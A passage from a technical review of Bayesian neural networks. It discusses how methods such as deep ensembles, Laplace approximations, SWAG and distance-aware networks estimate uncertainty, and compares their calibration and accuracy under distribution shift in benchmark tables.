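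| Deep ensemble | M points | M (often 5) | M |
| MultiSWAG | M Gaussians | M, plus extra SGD | M × S |

Daxberger and colleagues compared training and prediction times with those of a MAP network. Mean-field variational inference, deep ensembles and a method related to SGLD took two to five times as long for both. SWAG almost doubled training time and made prediction more than ten times slower, while the last-layer Laplace approximation added almost nothing to either.

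Shen and colleagues compared many of these methods on CIFAR-10, using a small ResNet-20. All the test images came from the same distribution as the training images.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Log score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 91.9 | −0.288 | 0.040 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1 | −0.289 | 0.053 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 91.5 | −0.284 | 0.033 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.9 | −0.242 | 0.008 |
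| SWAG | 92.5 | −0.230 | 0.024 |
| IVON | 92.7 | −0.219 | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble (5 networks) | 93.6 | −0.198 | 0.014 |
| Five IVON models | 94.4 | −0.179 | 0.029 |

Bayes by Backprop did no better than plain SGD, and the last-layer Laplace approximation did only slightly better. The deep ensemble had better accuracy and log score than every method that trains a single network. Combining five IVON models improved both further, but the ECE was worse than for one IVON model, probably because averaging lowers confidence while raising accuracy, which leaves the combination underconfident. Shen and colleagues developed IVON, which is a reason for some caution about its lead over the other single-network methods. But an earlier version won a 2021 competition whose organisers scored entries by how closely their predictions matched those of a compute-intensive reference posterior.

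### Is a deep ensemble Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian networks. They argue that Bayesian model averaging assumes one of the candidate models is true and uses the data to find it. Suppose one of two models assigns the data a log-probability 0.001 nats per example higher than the other does. After 50,000 examples, the posterior odds in its favour are e⁵⁰ to one, and the Bayesian average gives the other model almost no weight. An ensemble still weights both equally. If neither model is true, the combination may well predict better than either alone.

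With ordinary regularisation, a linear model's loss has a single minimum, so every member of an ensemble ends up with the same weights. The members don't disagree at all, even if there are only three training examples and the true posterior is very wide. Members of a deep ensemble disagree only because their loss has many minima.

*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* takes the opposite view, judging a method by how well it approximates the predictive integral. Samples from a single basin may all represent much the same function. Networks from different basins give more varied predictions, so a few of them can approximate the integral better than many samples from one Gaussian. In a small regression problem, an ensemble of 50 networks came closer to the true predictive distribution than single-basin variational inference, which was overconfident in the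 gaps between clusters of data.

Izmailov and colleagues tested the claim on larger networks, using HMC as the reference. The predictions of deep ensembles were about as close to HMC's as those of SGLD, and closer than those of mean-field variational inference. This is good evidence that a method not derived from Bayes' rule can approximate the Bayesian average better than one that is. But the ensembles' predictions still differed noticeably from HMC's, and adding members would not necessarily close the gap, because a very large ensemble converges to an average over the solutions that training tends to reach, which need not match the posterior average. SGLD and HMC, by contrast, approach the posterior as their steps shrink and their runs lengthen.

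Farquhar considers the label unhelpful. The classic arguments for Bayesian inference as the only rational way to reason apply to exact inference, but every practical method for neural networks is approximate, so these arguments give no reason to prefer Bayes by Backprop to an ensemble. Farquhar proposes judging an approximation by how useful its predictions are in tasks that depend on a particular Bayesian ability, such as identifying which new data would reduce uncertainty the most.

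## Does a Bayesian network's uncertainty grow away from its training data?

In Bayesian linear regression, it does. Suppose y = wx plus Gaussian noise, with a single unknown weight w and no intercept. Let the prior for w have mean 0 and variance 1, let the noise have variance 1, and let the squares of the training inputs sum to 9. Precisions (inverse variances) add, so the posterior precision of w is 1 + 9 = 10 and its variance is 0.1. The prediction multiplies any error in w by x, which gives

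$$\text{predictive variance} = 1 + 0.1\,x^2$$

This is 1.1 at x = 1 and 11 at x = 10. With several weights, the epistemic part becomes xᵀΣx, where Σ is the posterior covariance of the weights.

This variance grows with distance from the origin, not from the training data. Nine training inputs at x = 1 give the same posterior variance as a single one at x = 3. At x = 0 the epistemic part is zero even if no training input was nearby, because every line without an intercept passes through the origin. The formula also assumes that the relation is a straight line. If it bends beyond the training data, the errors will be larger than the variance indicates.

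A neural network can bend, and a classifier also turns its output into a probability. Both change how uncertainty behaves away from the data.

### Far from the data

Many networks use the ReLU activation, max(0, a), which is linear on each side of zero. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each one. If we move away from the origin in a fixed direction, we eventually enter a region that extends to infinity, and from then on the network's outputs change at a constant rate. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that the confidence of a ReLU classifier with fixed weights therefore approaches 100 per cent in almost every direction, provided no two classes' outputs have identical slopes.

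Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a Gaussian distribution over the weights changes this limit. The one-weight classifier from the previous section, with posterior mean 1 and standard deviation 1, shows how. At input x, the output before the function s has mean x and variance x², so the averaged probability is roughly

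$$s\!\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt{1 + \pi x^2/8}}\right) \;\longrightarrow\; s\!\left(\sqrt{8/\pi}\right) \approx 0.83$$

The mean and the standard deviation grow at the same rate, so their ratio approaches a constant. With the MAP weight alone, the confidence would approach 1.

The general theorem covers ReLU networks with two classes. It relies on the same approximate formula for the averaged probability and, if all layers are uncertain, on a linear approximation of the network. If only the last layer is uncertain, the far-away confidence is at most

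$$s\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}}\right)$$

where μ is the mean of the last layer's weights and λ_min is their variance in the direction that the Gaussian constrains most tightly. The Gaussian need not be a good approximation to the posterior, or have anything to do with Bayes' rule. The guarantee can also be very weak. If μ has length 1 and λ_min is 0.01, the bound is above 0.999999.

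A wider prior lowers confidence far from the training data, but also on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore chose the prior's width using images of random noise, on which they wanted low confidence. They then tested a last-layer Laplace approximation on a network trained on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar inputs were photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and scenes (LSUN), and random noise with its pixel values multiplied by 2,000.

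| Test inputs | Confidence, MAP (%) | Confidence, Laplace (%) | AUROC, MAP | AUROC, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1 | 92.8 | – | – |
| SVHN | 62.5 | 45.9 | 0.958 | 0.964 |
| LSUN | 74.5 | 57.4 | 0.919 | 0.927 |
| Scaled noise | 98.7 | 17.4 | 0.109 | 1.000 |

The improvement is very large for scaled noise, the case the theorem covers, but these inputs are no longer valid images. Detection barely improved for real photographs. The two-class guarantee also does not reliably extend to ten classes. On handwritten digits, the last-layer method was 99.9 per cent confident on the scaled noise, with an AUROC of 0.096, although a KFAC approximation over all layers reached an AUROC of 0.973.

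In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) deal with the remaining overconfidence by making the variance grow faster. They add to the trained network a random function with mean zero, built from infinitely many ReLU units spread over the input space. Its variance grows with the cube of the distance from the origin, so the standard deviation eventually outgrows the mean and the confidence falls to that of a uniform guess. In the one-weight example, adding a variance of x³/3 lowers the probability at x = 100 from 0.83 to 0.57. The method needs no retraining and leaves the network's mean output unchanged. It requires the data to lie close to the origin, where the added variance is negligible, and users can arrange this by centring and scaling the inputs.

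### Between clusters of data

An unfamiliar input can also lie in a gap between groups of training examples. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reported that mean-field variational inference did well on standard regression benchmarks but could fail catastrophically when test inputs came from such a gap.

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that this failure is unavoidable for small networks. Their theorems cover regression with fully connected, one-hidden-layer ReLU networks. The first applies when the weights are independent Gaussians and the straight line between two inputs passes through the origin. At any point on that line nearer to the origin than both ends, the variance is at most the sum of the variances at the ends. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at two clusters on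 opposite sides of the origin, it can't exceed 0.14 halfway between them, however wide the gap. The limit is tighter for Monte Carlo dropout that never drops the inputs, where the variance anywhere between two points is at most the larger of the variances at those points.

The proof for dropout is short. Fix the first layer's weights, and let aᵢ(x) be the input to hidden unit i, wᵢ its output weight and b the output bias. Because the output weights are independent, their variances simply add:

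$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\max(0, a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b]$$

Each squared term is zero on one side and curves upwards on the other, so their sum is convex and cannot be low at two points and high between them. Correlations between the weights could add negative terms and break this pattern, but the weights are independent under the approximate posterior. The result depends only on the form of that posterior, so no choice of prior or optimiser can change it.

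Mean-field inference and dropout are overconfident between clusters of data because of their approximations, not because of the model. The model was a possible cause because Bayesian linear regression also has a convex variance. Foong and colleagues tested this on a small problem with two clusters of data. HMC and exact inference in an infinitely wide network both gave much higher uncertainty in the gap, while mean-field inference and dropout were as confident there as at the data.

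A second hidden layer removes the restriction in principle. One unit can represent the desired mean, while another represents the desired standard deviation and feeds the output through a weight with mean 0 and variance 1. Foong and colleagues proved that, on any bounded region, such networks can match any continuous mean and variance arbitrarily closely. But when they trained deeper networks in the usual way, the standard deviation in the gap was often about ten times too small. When they started training from weights that gave the right uncertainty in the gap, maximising the ELBO removed it. Farquhar is more optimistic about depth, and shows a three-layer mean-field network with considerable uncertainty in a gap, though still less than HMC gives.

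Missing uncertainty of this kind can harm active learning, which labels the inputs a model is least certain about. Foong and colleagues tested this on data from ship propulsion systems, starting with 5 labelled examples and adding 50. They measured the typical size of the test errors, on a scale where always predicting the average scores about 1. With exact inference in the infinitely wide network, active learning reduced the error to 0.04, compared with 0.12 for random selection. For a mean-field network with one hidden layer, the error was 0.94 with active learning and 0.15 with random selection, because active learning never chose points from several clusters near the middle of the data. For a mean-field network with four hidden layers, active learning did about as well as random selection. Foong and colleagues picked this dataset because they had already seen active learning fail on it,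 so the results don't show how common such failures are.

### What exact inference guarantees

Even an exact posterior need not become more uncertain away from the training data. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, give a simple counterexample with only two candidate functions, g and h, which differ at every input. A few observations are enough to establish that g is right. The model then has no epistemic uncertainty anywhere, including at inputs very different from its training data. Its predictions there are also correct, provided that the true function is one of the two candidates.

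Uncertainty away from the data depends on which functions the prior allows and how much probability it gives them. D'Angelo and Henning study this with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A Gaussian process gives the function's values at any set of inputs a joint Gaussian distribution, and its kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the values at x and x′. A Bayesian network with suitably scaled random weights becomes a Gaussian process as its layers grow infinitely wide. In this limit, inference is exact for regression with constant Gaussian noise.

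The RBF kernel, which falls off with the squared distance between two inputs, behaves as one would hope. With a prior variance of 1 and a length scale of 1, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2). After one observation at x = 0 with noise variance 0.1, the variance of the function is

$$1 - \frac{k(x, 0)^2}{1 + 0.1}$$

which is 0.09 at x = 0, 0.67 at x = 1 and 0.9999 at x = 3. Observations reduce uncertainty only in their own neighbourhood, and elsewhere it returns to the level of the prior. With many observations, the reduction resembles an estimate of how densely the training inputs cover each region.

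The kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network lacks both properties that make this work. Its prior variance changes from place to place, and the covariance between two inputs doesn't follow the distance between them. D'Angelo and Henning found that the network's uncertainty reflected the location of the data poorly in two-dimensional problems, and HMC on networks of ordinary width gave similar results. When they fitted an infinitely wide ReLU network to pairs of handwritten digits, some test digits had much higher uncertainty than a picture of clothing. The prior on the weights also affects the uncertainty. Two priors that differed only in whether the variance shrank with layer width fitted the same data well, but gave very different uncertainty elsewhere.

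Networks with cosine or RBF activations come close to the RBF kernel, so a designer can make uncertainty grow away from the data. However, D'Angelo and Henning caution that the link between uncertainty and data density probably weakens badly in high dimensions. This behaviour can also conflict with accuracy. When they fitted periodic data, a kernel that only allows periodic functions had about half the average squared test error of an RBF kernel (0.014 versus 0.029). But its uncertainty stayed low far from the data because it could continue the pattern, so it was of little use for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

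### Priors over functions

If the prior over functions determines whether uncertainty grows away from the training data, it makes sense to specify that prior directly. An independent Gaussian prior over the weights is convenient, but it is hard to tell what it implies about the network's predictions.

Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, add noise to the current inputs at each training step, which moves them away from the training distribution, and train the network to give a wide range of answers there. Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, reformulate variational inference so that both prior and posterior are distributions over functions, and develop an approximation that works for large networks.

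This approach can fail because KL(q ‖ p) is infinite if q gives probability to something that p rules out entirely. A network with finitely many weights can only produce a restricted set of functions, and a typical Gaussian process gives that whole set a probability of zero. The ELBO is then minus infinity for every q, so maximising it can't select one. In *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, Cinquin and Bamler (2024) replace the KL divergence with a regularised version that stays finite. Their method reproduced the properties of the Gaussian process prior and was competitive with other Bayesian networks at detecting OOD inputs.

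D'Angelo and Henning point out that all the function-space methods they reviewed enforce the prior on a set of inputs that the user has to choose, which limits these methods in practice. To get high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, the user must include something like those inputs in the set, which is close to training on OOD data. Choosing the set is easy when the inputs lie on a line or a plane, but the space of possible images is far too large to cover.

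### Distance-aware networks

Another response is to build distance into the network itself. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, call a model distance-aware if its uncertainty rises with the distance between an input and the training data, under a distance that is meaningful for the task. They justify this goal with a worst-case argument. Let r(x) be the probability that x belongs to the familiar region, and suppose that outside this region the labels could follow any distribution at all. For K classes, the prediction with the best worst-case Brier score is

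$$p(y \mid x) = r(x)\,p_{\text{familiar}}(y \mid x) + (1 - r(x))\,\frac{1}{K}$$

With two classes, for instance, a prediction of (0.5, 0.5) always has a Brier score of 0.5, while (0.9, 0.1) scores 1.62 if the less likely class is correct. The argument treats nature as an adversary, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is too pessimistic when an unfamiliar input resembles a known class, as a pickup truck resembles a truck.

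SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) changes an ordinary network in two places. It replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty rises as an input's features get farther from those of the training data. This doesn't help if the earlier layers map unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones, a failure known as feature collapse. SNGP therefore also applies spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer's weights can stretch their input. In a residual network, each block computes x + g(x). If g's outputs for any two inputs are at most α times as far apart as the inputs, with α < 1, then the block's outputs are at least 1 − α times as far apart as the inputs.

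*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) shows on a two-dimensional toy problem that SNGP needs both spectral normalisation and a Gaussian process layer. Without spectral normalisation, the network stayed confident on unfamiliar points because their features had collapsed, and with an ordinary last layer it stayed confident far from the data. Prediction takes one pass through the network plus a small computation for the variance, so it is much faster than averaging over weight samples. The paper reports that SNGP beat other single-network methods on image and language tasks, and that combining it with ensembles helped further. But spectral normalisation preserves distances between raw inputs, which for images can be a poor measure of differences in meaning.

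### A prior that depends on the test input

In a standard Bayesian neural network, the posterior over the weights is the same for every test input. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) introduce VIDS (variational inference under distribution shift), which lets the prior, and hence the posterior, depend on the test input x₀.

Slavutsky and Blei use a logistic regression on two features to argue for changing the prior. One feature always equals ½ in the training data, so the data can only determine the sum β₀ + β₂/2 of the intercept and half that feature's weight. They argue that a test input with a new value of the feature should make us less certain, even before we see its label. But an ordinary posterior already becomes less certain at such an input. If β₀ and β₂ have independent priors with variance 1 and the data fix the sum exactly,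 the variance of β₀ + β₂x is 0 at x = ½ and 16.2 at x = 5. The example alone therefore doesn't show that the prior has to change.

VIDS defines its prior through an energy function:

$$E(w) = \int \left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(y \mid x_i, w) + \ln p(y \mid x_0, w)\right] dy, \qquad p(w \mid x_{1:N}, x_0) \propto e^{E(w)}$$

The integral runs over all possible answers y, so the prior uses the inputs but not their labels. For two classes it becomes a sum. If pᵢ is the probability that weights w give the first class at input i, the prior is proportional to

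$$p_0(1 - p_0)\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1 - p_i)$$

Each factor is largest, at 0.25, when the predicted probability is 0.5. Weights that give a probability of 0.99 at x₀ get a factor of 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. The labels counteract this preference for uncertain predictions at the training inputs, but x₀ has no label, so the prediction there stays uncertain unless the training data determine it.

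Computing a separate posterior for every test input would take far too long, so VIDS uses amortised inference: it trains a single network to output the approximate posterior. This network takes the average features of the training set and the features of x₀, and returns the mean and variance of an independent Gaussian for each weight in the last layer. The earlier layers stay fixed, so VIDS, like the last-layer Laplace approximation, treats inputs with the same features identically.

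The inference network also needs examples of shifted inputs. Slavutsky and Blei create them by drawing small random samples from the training data, with replacement. By chance, some of these synthetic environments differ noticeably from the full dataset. Training maximises the sum of the ELBOs over all environments, with a penalty on their variance, so that the posterior works in every environment and not only on average.

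A theorem supports this procedure. If the input space is divided into bins, and the test data fall only into bins that also contain training data, then with enough samples at least one will probably be close to the test distribution. But the number of samples needed can be astronomical. In one experiment, 10 per cent of the training images and 90 per cent of the test images were corrupted. The probability that a random sample of 20 training images contains at least 18 corrupted ones is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The experiment used 10 environments at each of 25 training steps, so the theorem cannot explain its success. Slavutsky and Blei also multiplied the ELBO's KL term by between 0.001 and 0.01, which gives the new prior much less influence than Bayes' rule would.

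The experiments compared VIDS with SNGP and two other methods that account for distance or density, DUE and DUL. In a regression problem, the training inputs ran from 0 to 0.5 and the test inputs from 0 to 1. In a classification problem, the training data had a gap around the decision boundary.

| Method | Regression error (RMSE) | Classification accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIDS | 0.068 | 0.900 | 0.011 |
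| DUL | 0.081 | 0.900 | 0.018 |
| DUE | 0.110 | 0.880 | 0.034 |
| SNGP | 0.488 | 0.844 | 0.099 |

On real data, VIDS had the highest accuracy in all six classification tests, three with corrupted CIFAR-10 images and three with photographs of faces. It also had the lowest average error on three small regression datasets. These results don't measure calibration. The numerical evidence for better calibration comes from one synthetic problem with a single input variable, and that comparison did not include deep ensembles or a standard Bayesian network.

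### Is distance the right target?

Slavutsky and Blei also question whether uncertainty should track distance from the training data. Consider a logistic regression with one input, where the probability of class A rises from near 0 to near 1 as x increases. If the training data lie close to the decision boundary, the model learns where the boundary is, and test inputs at either extreme are easy to classify despite being far from the data. If the training data lie only at the extremes, they don't determine where the boundary is, and the model will make mistakes in the middle. A purely distance-based method would raise its uncertainty in both cases, although only the shift towards the boundary causes errors. The example assumes that the logistic curve holds everywhere. If class B became common again at very large x, the model could misclassify those distant inputs too, and nothing in the training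 data would reveal the problem.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's uncertainty concerns which of the known labels is correct, whereas out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is meant to determine whether the input came from a different distribution. A network that separates cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as a cat if the airplane has the features that distinguish cats from dogs. Conversely, an in-distribution photograph is ambiguous if it shows two objects. In their experiments, uncertainty scores separated such multi-object ImageNet photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

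Measuring distance between features doesn't necessarily help. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training hadn't required the network to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped almost completely, and a standard distance score had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

They also object to epistemic uncertainty in particular. As the training set grows, the posterior narrows, and with unlimited data it has no uncertainty left, even though OOD inputs still exist. In the regression example at the start of this section, if the squares of the training inputs sum to 999 instead of 9, the epistemic variance at x = 10 falls from 10 to 0.1, even if all the new data lie near x = 1. Li and colleagues saw the same effect with a last-layer Laplace approximation. As they added training data, its detection of OOD images got worse,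 approaching that of the MAP solution.

This objection is strongest for models with a fixed set of features. With the RBF kernel above, the variance at x = 3 would still be 0.9999 after a million observations at x = 0. Whether epistemic uncertainty disappears away from the data therefore depends on the prior, as D'Angelo and Henning argue. Many applications also have little data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) found that Bayesian scores detected OOD inputs better than non-Bayesian ones with 5,000 or fewer training examples.

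The right measure also depends on what the user wants to know. Someone with a blurred photograph of a dog mainly needs to know whether the label "dog" is likely to be right, and uncertainty about the label is a sensible measure of that. Li and colleagues themselves warn against sacrificing accuracy for detection. When they trained a network to be uncertain on a varied set of outside images, its accuracy under covariate shift fell by more than 10 per cent.

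The airplane is a harder case, because every label the classifier can give is wrong, yet its uncertainty may still be low. Li and colleagues conclude that a detector should estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution. Liu and colleagues' worst-case rule needs essentially the same quantity, r(x), in addition to the ordinary prediction. Training on labels alone does little to make a network learn this quantity.

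## How well do Bayesian neural networks hold up when inputs shift?

Averaging the predictions of several weight settings usually makes a classifier more accurate and less overconfident under distribution shift. The largest and most reliable gains come from combining independently trained networks. But the gains vary greatly between tasks, and even the best methods can remain badly overconfident.

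### Corrupted images, advertisements and bacteria

Most later comparisons follow the pattern set by Ovadia and colleagues, who trained and tuned every model on unshifted data, then measured its accuracy and calibration as the shift grew stronger. They compared an ordinary network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference and a deep ensemble of ten networks. They also tried dropout and variational inference in the last layer alone. The table gives results across 80 corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. A quarter of these versions gave scores worse than the upper quartile.

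| Method | Brier score, median | Brier score, upper quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.425 | 0.747 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.670 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 0.633 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Variational inference | 0.363 | 0.604 | 0.064 | 0.187 |
| Variational inference, last layer | 0.431 | 0.732 | 0.135 | 0.275 |
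| Deep ensemble | 0.299 | 0.572 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Good calibration on unshifted images did not predict good calibration under shift. Temperature scaling made the network well calibrated on unshifted test images, and its median calibration error almost matched the ensemble's, but its upper-quartile error was much larger. Variational inference in the last layer was hardly better than using no uncertainty method.

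An ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as a single network, so its advantage might come from size. To check this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks. Under medium and strong shift, the wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals. Ensembles kept improving up to 50 members, but the first five gave most of the gain.

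Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on unshifted handwritten digits but by far the best Brier score when the digits were strongly rotated. This ranking did not hold on the other datasets. On CIFAR-10 the method needed careful tuning and randomised only one layer in each residual block, and Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get working on ImageNet.

The ensemble's lead was also less clear in predicting clicks on 37 million online advertisements. The experimenters simulated shift by replacing categorical features with random values. The ensemble had a median Brier score of 0.366, compared with 0.385 for the ordinary network, but its median ECE was no better (0.100 versus 0.097). Dropout had the lowest ECE, at 0.085, and a better Brier score than the ensemble when more than 60 per cent of the values were random. Temperature scaling made the ordinary network's Brier score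 slightly worse, at 0.391.

All the methods had room for improvement in a test on bacterial DNA, where classifiers trained on ten classes of bacteria were tested on a mixture of those and 60 new ones. Ensembles did best, but of the predictions they made with at least 90 per cent confidence, fewer than 65 per cent were correct. That figure depends on the proportion of new classes in the mixture, since any label given to a new class is wrong.

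### New cameras, regions and writers

In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) went further than synthetic corruptions. They used six datasets from WILDS, a benchmark collection in which the test data differ from the training data in realistic ways, such as photographs from new camera locations or reviews by new writers. For five of the six tasks, they fine-tuned a pretrained network, meaning they trained it further on the new task. They tested most methods both as single models and as ensembles.

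To distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, they removed the absolute value from the ECE:

$$\mathrm{sECE} = \sum_s \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_s) - \mathrm{conf}(B_s)\bigr)$$

Without the absolute value, the bins no longer matter and the sum is overall accuracy minus average confidence, so a negative value means overconfidence. The table shows two image tasks. The first is recognising animals in photographs from new camera traps. The second is classifying buildings and land use in satellite images from later years, scored on the region of the world where each model did worst.

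| Method | Animals: accuracy (%) | Animals: signed error | Land use: accuracy (%) | Land use: signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP solution | 70.8 | −0.140 | 31.0 | −0.526 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 69.4 | −0.052 | 21.2 | −0.590 |
| Last-layer Bayes by Backprop | 71.8 | −0.093 | 30.6 | −0.448 |
| SWAG | 73.3 | −0.117 | 30.8 | −0.500 |
| Deep ensemble | 75.2 | −0.015 | 34.2 | −0.271 |
| MultiSWAG | 76.2 | −0.033 | 33.8 | −0.270 |

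The two multi-basin methods are the most accurate on both tasks and greatly reduce overconfidence. On the animal photographs, the deep ensemble is almost perfectly calibrated on average. On the satellite images, it is right 34 per cent of the time with an average confidence of 61 per cent. That confidence is much better than the MAP solution's 84 per cent, but still too high to rely on safely.

In the one regression task, predicting wealth from satellite images of Africa, the differences in accuracy were smaller than the statistical noise. Ensembles were still better calibrated than single networks, though all were overconfident.

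Ensembles did not help with text. Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to detect toxic comments and to predict the star ratings of product reviews. On the first task, they measured accuracy on comments mentioning the demographic group for which the model did worst. The MAP solution scored 42.0 per cent and the deep ensemble 41.9, while Bayes by Backprop, a variational method, reached 53.7 when applied to the last layer. On the reviews, it was also more accurate than the ensemble, but it was less well calibrated than the MAP solution, with an ECE of 0.154 compared with 0.067.

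Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the text ensembles failed because all members started from the same pretrained weights and ended up in the same basin. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because their image ensembles also started from shared pretrained weights, with only the last layers initialised differently, and still beat single networks by a wide margin. Both text tasks used DistilBERT, so the failure may be specific to that model.

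The study also traced a sharp drop in accuracy on the shifted test set of Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, to the network's batch normalisation layers, which used averages from the training images. When Seligmann and colleagues computed those averages from each batch of test images instead, the accuracy gap between familiar and shifted images disappeared. A comparison of Bayesian methods on the original network would largely have measured how well they compensated for the training averages.

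### Adding local spread to an ensemble

MultiSWAG, which replaces each network in a deep ensemble with a small distribution over weights, should approximate the posterior better than the plain ensemble. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested whether such local distributions improve predictions. They trained 30 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, covering images, film reviews and the energies of molecules. Around each network they fitted a SWAG distribution, a last-layer Laplace approximation and a more flexible version of the latter, then combined up to 20 networks at a time.

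Local distributions helped single networks but not large ensembles. These are the log scores on unshifted CIFAR-100 images:

| Networks combined | One point each | SWAG around each | Last-layer Laplace around each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.022 | −0.960 | −0.997 |
| 5 | −0.799 | −0.802 | −0.813 |
| 20 | −0.755 | −0.772 | −0.779 |

The reversal was not due to too few weight samples, since results stopped improving at about 200. Letting the members have unequal weights did not help either, because when Jordahn and colleagues fitted those weights to held-out data, they came out almost exactly equal. Shrinking the local distributions improved the log score in nearly every case they tried, which suggests that the combined models were too uncertain.

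Averaging the predictions of calibrated classifiers can produce an underconfident ensemble. Suppose three calibrated classifiers each choose between two equally common classes with 80 per cent confidence, and make their errors independently. If all three choose class A, the probability of A is 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98 per cent, but their average prediction is still 80 per cent. If only two choose A, the probability is 80 per cent and the average is 60 per cent. The effect is weaker in real networks because they make many of the same errors, but an ensemble can still benefit from members that are individually overconfident. Calibrating each member by tuning its local distribution removes that overconfidence.

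Under shift, extra uncertainty may be an advantage because most models become overconfident. In Jordahn and colleagues' tests, large ensembles with local distributions were slightly better at detecting OOD inputs than plain ones, at the cost of worse predictions on familiar data. They did not measure accuracy or calibration on shifted data. However, results that Seligmann and colleagues report for corrupted CIFAR-10 images show the same trade-off in the predictions themselves:

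| Corruption level | Log score, deep ensemble | Log score, MultiSWAG | Signed error, deep ensemble | Signed error, MultiSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | −0.174 | −0.258 | +0.003 | +0.099 |
| 1 | −0.305 | −0.383 | −0.003 | +0.117 |
| 3 | −0.518 | −0.556 | −0.027 | +0.117 |
| 5 (strongest) | −0.937 | −0.841 | −0.075 | +0.082 |

MultiSWAG is underconfident at every corruption level and has a worse log score than the deep ensemble until the corruption is severe. The deep ensemble starts out calibrated and becomes overconfident as corruption increases. The better choice therefore depends on how strong a shift the user expects.

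### Sleep recordings from other laboratories

Sørensen and colleagues compared nine methods on the rodent sleep recordings described earlier. Each 24-hour recording has two channels from the brain and one from a muscle. The classifier labels every four-second window as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. They used 169 recordings of ordinary mice for training, 36 for choosing settings and another 36 for the test on familiar data.

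The shifted data consisted of 28 recordings of mice with narcolepsy and 22 recordings from three outside laboratories, which included mutant mice and rats. The second channel in the outside recordings came from the surface of the brain, whereas in the training data it came from an electrode deep inside.

The study used two small networks, each with about a million weights. U-Sleep is purely convolutional, while CNN-GRU adds a recurrent layer that carries information from one window to the next. Besides methods already introduced, the study tested stochastic weight averaging (SWA), a single network that uses only the mean of SWAG's Gaussian, and MultiSWA, an ensemble of such networks. All ensembles had ten members. Sørensen and colleagues chose settings by macro-F1 on familiar mice, so they did not tune any method to the shifts. The scores under shift are averages over the five groups of animals.

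| Method | U-Sleep: F1, familiar (%) | U-Sleep: F1, shifted (%) | U-Sleep: log score, shifted | CNN-GRU: F1, familiar (%) | CNN-GRU: F1, shifted (%) | CNN-GRU: log score, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP solution | 89.7 | 76.0 | −0.481 | 90.5 | 77.1 | −0.423 |
| Temperature scaling | 89.7 | 76.0 | −0.460 | 90.5 | 77.1 | −0.396 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 89.7 | 76.0 | −0.481 | 90.5 | 77.1 | −0.423 |
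| Variational gradient descent | 90.6 | 75.2 | −0.473 | 91.5 | 79.2 | −0.356 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 90.5 | 79.6 | −0.415 | 90.8 | 77.4 | −0.390 |
| SGLD | 91.7 | 80.6 | −0.362 | 91.2 | 78.7 | −0.375 |
| SWA | 91.5 | 78.0 | −0.435 | 91.7 | 77.2 | −0.396 |
| SWAG | 91.7 | 79.2 | −0.376 | 91.8 | 78.8 | −0.361 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.7 | 82.1 | −0.299 | 91.3 | 79.7 | −0.347 |
| MultiSWA | 91.9 | 82.2 | −0.315 | 91.9 | 77.7 | −0.382 |
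| MultiSWAG | 91.9 | 82.5 | −0.311 | 91.9 | 78.9 | −0.352 |

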